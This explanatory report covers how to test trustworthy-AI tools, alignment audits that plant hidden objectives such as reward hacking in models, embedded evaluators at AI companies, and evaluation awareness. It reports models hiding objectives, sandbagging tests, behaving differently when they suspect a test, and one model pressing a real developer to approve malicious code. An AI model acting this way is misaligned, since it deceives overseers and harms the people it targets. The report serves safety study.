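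FAITH is a four-year project that started in January 2024. Its seven pilots are in fields such as education, wastewater treatment and care for older people. By June 2025 it had produced more than 50 measures of trustworthiness and several tools, including TrustGuard, a checklist-based program for assessing risks. CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness* reports that people from all seven pilots tried the methods in workshops and practice runs, and that their feedback improved the requirements and usability. In June 2026, the public list on CORDIS still had no evaluation of the pilots.

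The most informative findings so far come from ATC, a company that built tools for both projects. In *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*, ATC acknowledges that users without technical training often struggle to understand the trade-offs between a model's properties, so they can't say with confidence which improvement they need most. To help them, ATC translates the technical choices into everyday examples. Many assessment tools also handle generative AI poorly.

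A user's preferences are an incomplete standard for trustworthiness. A port manager who ranks fairness last may get the system he wants, but it may disadvantage some shipping companies. A test of a trustworthy-AI tool should therefore measure what happens to the people affected as well as whether the user is satisfied.

### How to test a tool's effect

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators first write down a theory of change, a chain of statements about how using the tool is supposed to achieve its aim. Their example is a form for documenting datasets. The theory is that if a dataset's creators record its important characteristics, and developers read the form before choosing data, then developers will use the data only for suitable tasks. An evaluator can check each link separately, since even a well-completed form won't help if developers don't read it.

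Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether an impact assessment helps hospitals find faults in AI systems. It could commission a version of a patient-summary application with ten known faults, such as omitting allergies from long records or keeping patients' data for longer than hospital policy allows. The application would also have ten features that look worrying but are sound. Someone other than the assessment's developer should choose the faults and include some that its questions do not mention. Otherwise the test would mostly show that people can find faults when the assessment points to them.

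The ministry would then recruit teams of similar size and experience and draw lots to decide which ones get the tool. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average per team | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Sound features wrongly flagged, of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Faults corrected | 3 | 3 |
| Hours of work | 20 | 32 |

Teams with the tool found two more faults, and could truthfully have told a survey that it revealed risks they would have missed. But they also raised three times as many false alarms. On the *d*′ measure, calculated from these averages, their ability to tell faults from sound features fell slightly:

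without the tool: *z*(0.4) − *z*(0.1) ≈ 1.0

with the tool: *z*(0.6) − *z*(0.3) ≈ 0.8

The tool mainly made the teams more suspicious. They worked 12 hours longer but corrected no more faults than before. The ministry would need to find out why they did not correct the extra faults. Perhaps they ran out of time, or nobody in the team had the authority to change the design.

A third group could work without the tool but spend as long on the task as the teams that have it. If this group also finds six faults, the benefit comes from the extra time, and a reminder to take longer would be cheaper than new software. None of the Australian survey questions could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the extra time.

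The test needs a fair number of teams. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

teams per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between teams / difference to detect)²

If the number of faults found has a standard deviation of two between teams, detecting a gain of two faults takes about 16 teams in each group, and detecting a gain of one takes about 64. A team of five people counts as one observation, because its members influence one another. Australia's whole pilot involved 21 agencies, so a test like this would probably need several countries or a large health service.

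Researchers have used planted faults in this way to test auditing tools for large language models. Such a test mainly measures efficacy, since the teams know they are in an exercise. To measure effectiveness, the ministry could introduce the tool in 20 randomly chosen hospitals a year before 20 others. At the end of that year, outside testers who did not know which hospitals had the tool would examine the AI systems at all 40 in the same way. This trial would be closer to real life but harder to control. Staff may move between hospitals and take the tool with them. The tool's developers may also change it halfway through, so the ministry should test one fixed version.

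Few developers of free checklists could pay to have them tested. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where the US government set up the What Works Clearinghouse to review evaluations of teaching methods. A similar body for trustworthy-AI tools could set standards for tests and publish the results. It could start with the tools that governments recommend or plan to require, since a useless one would waste thousands of people's time.

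### Can anyone measure an ethical aim?

Counting faults may seem a crude way to judge a tool meant to promote fairness or accountability. People disagree about what these words mean, and a single measure can build in one side's definition unnoticed. Some tools are also meant to make a team consider people it has ignored, which may not lead to any particular correction.

This objection has some support from education. Berman and colleagues cite critics who argue that fixed "learning outcomes" can measure how well students take tests, ignore the differences between subjects and discourage new ideas. Testing trustworthy-AI tools could cause similar problems. If every tool had to pass a test with the same ten faults, developers would soon build tools very good at finding those ten.

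The objection is strong against any claim to have measured fairness as a whole, but much weaker against narrower claims, such as that staff using a checklist notice more missing allergies or consult more patients. Researchers run useful trials in schools, which are also complicated. A developer who insists that a tool's effect can't be measured also has little basis for telling customers that it has one.

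Several of the dangers have practical remedies. Evaluators can vary the planted faults between tests and use more than one measure. They can also record unexpected effects, good or bad, as some education researchers recommend. If workplaces differ too much for a clean comparison, Berman and colleagues suggest studying which conditions, such as support from managers, go with successful use. Such a study can help an organisation decide whether it is ready for a tool, but it cannot show that the tool caused the success.

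The choice of measures is partly an ethical decision, so the people an AI system affects should have a say in it. Patients, for example, might care most about an error that engineers consider minor. Patients could also help to evaluate a tool meant to encourage reflection. Their representatives could read the records of each team's discussions, without knowing which teams had used the tool, and judge how seriously each team had considered patients.

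## Audit teams for frontier models

Planted faults, like those in the health ministry's invented trial, are also the best way to test people who audit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviour, such as quietly favouring one country's interests. If auditors study an ordinary model for a week and find nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. But if researchers have first trained the model to misbehave in a particular way, they can check the auditors' report against the behaviour they planted.

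### An audit with a known answer

In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues high scores from whatever grades it in training, even when those scores no longer reflect what the developers want. Four teams of people who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

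In one technique from that work, an auditor makes the model write the user's next message. This message may contain information that the model would withhold as the assistant, because training a model not to confess mostly affects what it writes in that role.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for such a team's chance of success runs from about 19% to 99%. The kind of access auditors have also matters. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and others, some models deliberately underperformed on capability tests, and auditors who could see only inputs and outputs could not reliably identify them.

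### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because skilled auditors are scarce and a team that knows the answer cannot investigate the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, since it can start fresh each time.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. One copy gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another "solves" impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. That makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

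The investigator, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written a fixed amount of text, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if an AI judge decided that any of the ten was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model, and each success rate below is based on 896 attempts.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
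|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. Without a helper, this technique and the two below it in the table had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. They became useful when the helper, a second AI model, wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. The investigator often did not use a technique that it had to operate by itself. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

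A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator who uses it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Petri, for example, had put every model through 106 scenarios. With its reports, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, partly because it asked far fewer questions of its own. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers, did more harm. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

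An investigator can misinterpret accurate evidence. For example, one model becomes increasingly excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. They could still help much more in a particular case. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chat alone, and in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model. Using a helper to choose the first words of the model's reply worked in 15 of 16 attempts.

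These results apply to one fairly small AI investigator, and people or stronger models may use the same tools better. The researchers also developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are. More importantly, the score doesn't count false alarms, so an investigator could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed with the tenth guess. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark also can't show how often an investigator would accuse a model without one. Adding unmodified copies of Llama would help, although Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama has quirks of its own, so some "wrong" guesses may describe real faults.

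### How natural is a planted fault?

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered nearly as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools and the same 14 behaviours, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the tougher training. Text completion with a helper found about 85% of the behaviours planted through documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies about 31% for those planted through conversations, so testing it only on document-trained models would have made it seem much more effective than it was overall.

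Nobody knows which of these models, if any, a model with a natural fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find. They cite research by Minder and others showing that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural fault may develop more diffusely over a long training process. The investigator also knew there was a planted behaviour to look for, an assurance real auditors don't have. However, a natural fault may be easier to find if training has not taught the model to hide it.

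If planted faults are generally easier to find than natural ones, an audit method that misses them is unlikely to do well on natural faults, but a method that finds them still needs a harder test. Developers could provide one by keeping old versions of models in which they later discovered a natural fault. They could mix these with versions in which nobody has found a comparable fault and give them all to auditors who had not heard about the discovery.

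### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside auditors need a company's permission to use most of these tools on its unreleased models. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before then. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

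In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic began with METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with programmers. Six of METR's staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

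OpenAI announced four narrower arrangements in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
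| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

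In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so that someone outside the management sees the parts withheld from the public.

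Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages, where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to show them. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

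### Access without published evidence

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter even when the evaluator has good access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

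METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

Redactions had mattered much less in a pilot earlier that year, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An evaluator that sees more of a company's commercial secrets will probably base more of its reasoning on evidence it cannot publish. The comparison does not prove this, because the two reports addressed different questions.

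In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied that the company could not give the committee the full report because the redacted information could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and said Anthropic continues to assess this trade-off. One compromise would be to let a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, review the same evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions.

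### Would evaluators soften their findings?

Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's concern that evaluators may leave things out of their findings to keep their access and contracts. She said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

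If evaluators soften their findings even a little to keep their access to models, their favourable reports can become much less informative. Suppose an evaluator would report "low risk" for 90% of low-risk models and 10% of high-risk ones. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that a model is low-risk by 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. If the wish to keep access raises the 10% to 45%, the same report multiplies the odds by only 2. An unfavourable report remains fairly convincing, because the evaluator had a reason not to write it.

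Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

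The evaluators respond mainly by disclosing their terms and limiting their financial ties. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment, apart from free use of its models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. However, operational independence seems difficult when the company supplies the office, equipment and permission to enter.

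METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the published version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These criticisms show that METR will contradict a company that gives it access, but not whether it would have been harsher if it had nothing to lose.

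Softening is especially hard to detect when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to prove wrong. Methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control are also unsettled. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute each one. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will check the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Evaluators have less room to soften their findings when they must report on a claim this specific.

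California is trying to make evaluators more accountable. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether companies should have to admit embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit. Standards and a registry may help exclude incompetent or undisclosed evaluators, but they do less about the pressure Bauer-Kahan described as long as companies can decide whom to invite back. A legal duty to admit evaluators would address that pressure more directly, especially if a public body chose them.

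### Models that suspect a test

Even a fully independent evaluator can get misleading results if the model suspects that someone is testing it. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model's good behaviour in those cases may be general, or it may depend on the model thinking that evaluators are watching.

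An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of the tests that it takes for real work and in none of those that it suspects. If it suspects 96 of 100 tests, only four can reveal the problem, and the chance that it behaves well in all four is

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 66%

If it suspected none of the tests, the chance that it would behave well in all 100 would be

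0.9<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.003%

The evaluator would report 100 good results either way.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. The model may consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may act as it would elsewhere. Evaluators also need to compare the figure with the rate in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test just as often during real work, its suspicion alone would not make the tests unrepresentative. But a rate of 96% leaves evaluators very few cases without suspicion, which they need to check whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

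Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it pressed a software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

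Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The original incident supports this, because the developer was real. A model that attacks whenever it concludes that nobody will get hurt is dangerous if it reaches that conclusion too easily.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Evaluators could investigate by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the model behaves equally well in both, awareness becomes a less likely explanation. This works only if the model is less suspicious of the more realistic version, which is difficult to achieve when it almost always considers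 whether it is being tested.

Embedded evaluators can also examine what models did during real work inside the company. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers internal use, and METR will study records from an actual training run. A model may still suspect a test during real work, but any effect on its behavior is part of how it behaves in practice. These records can't cover dangerous situations that have not yet come up, so evaluators will still need to construct some.
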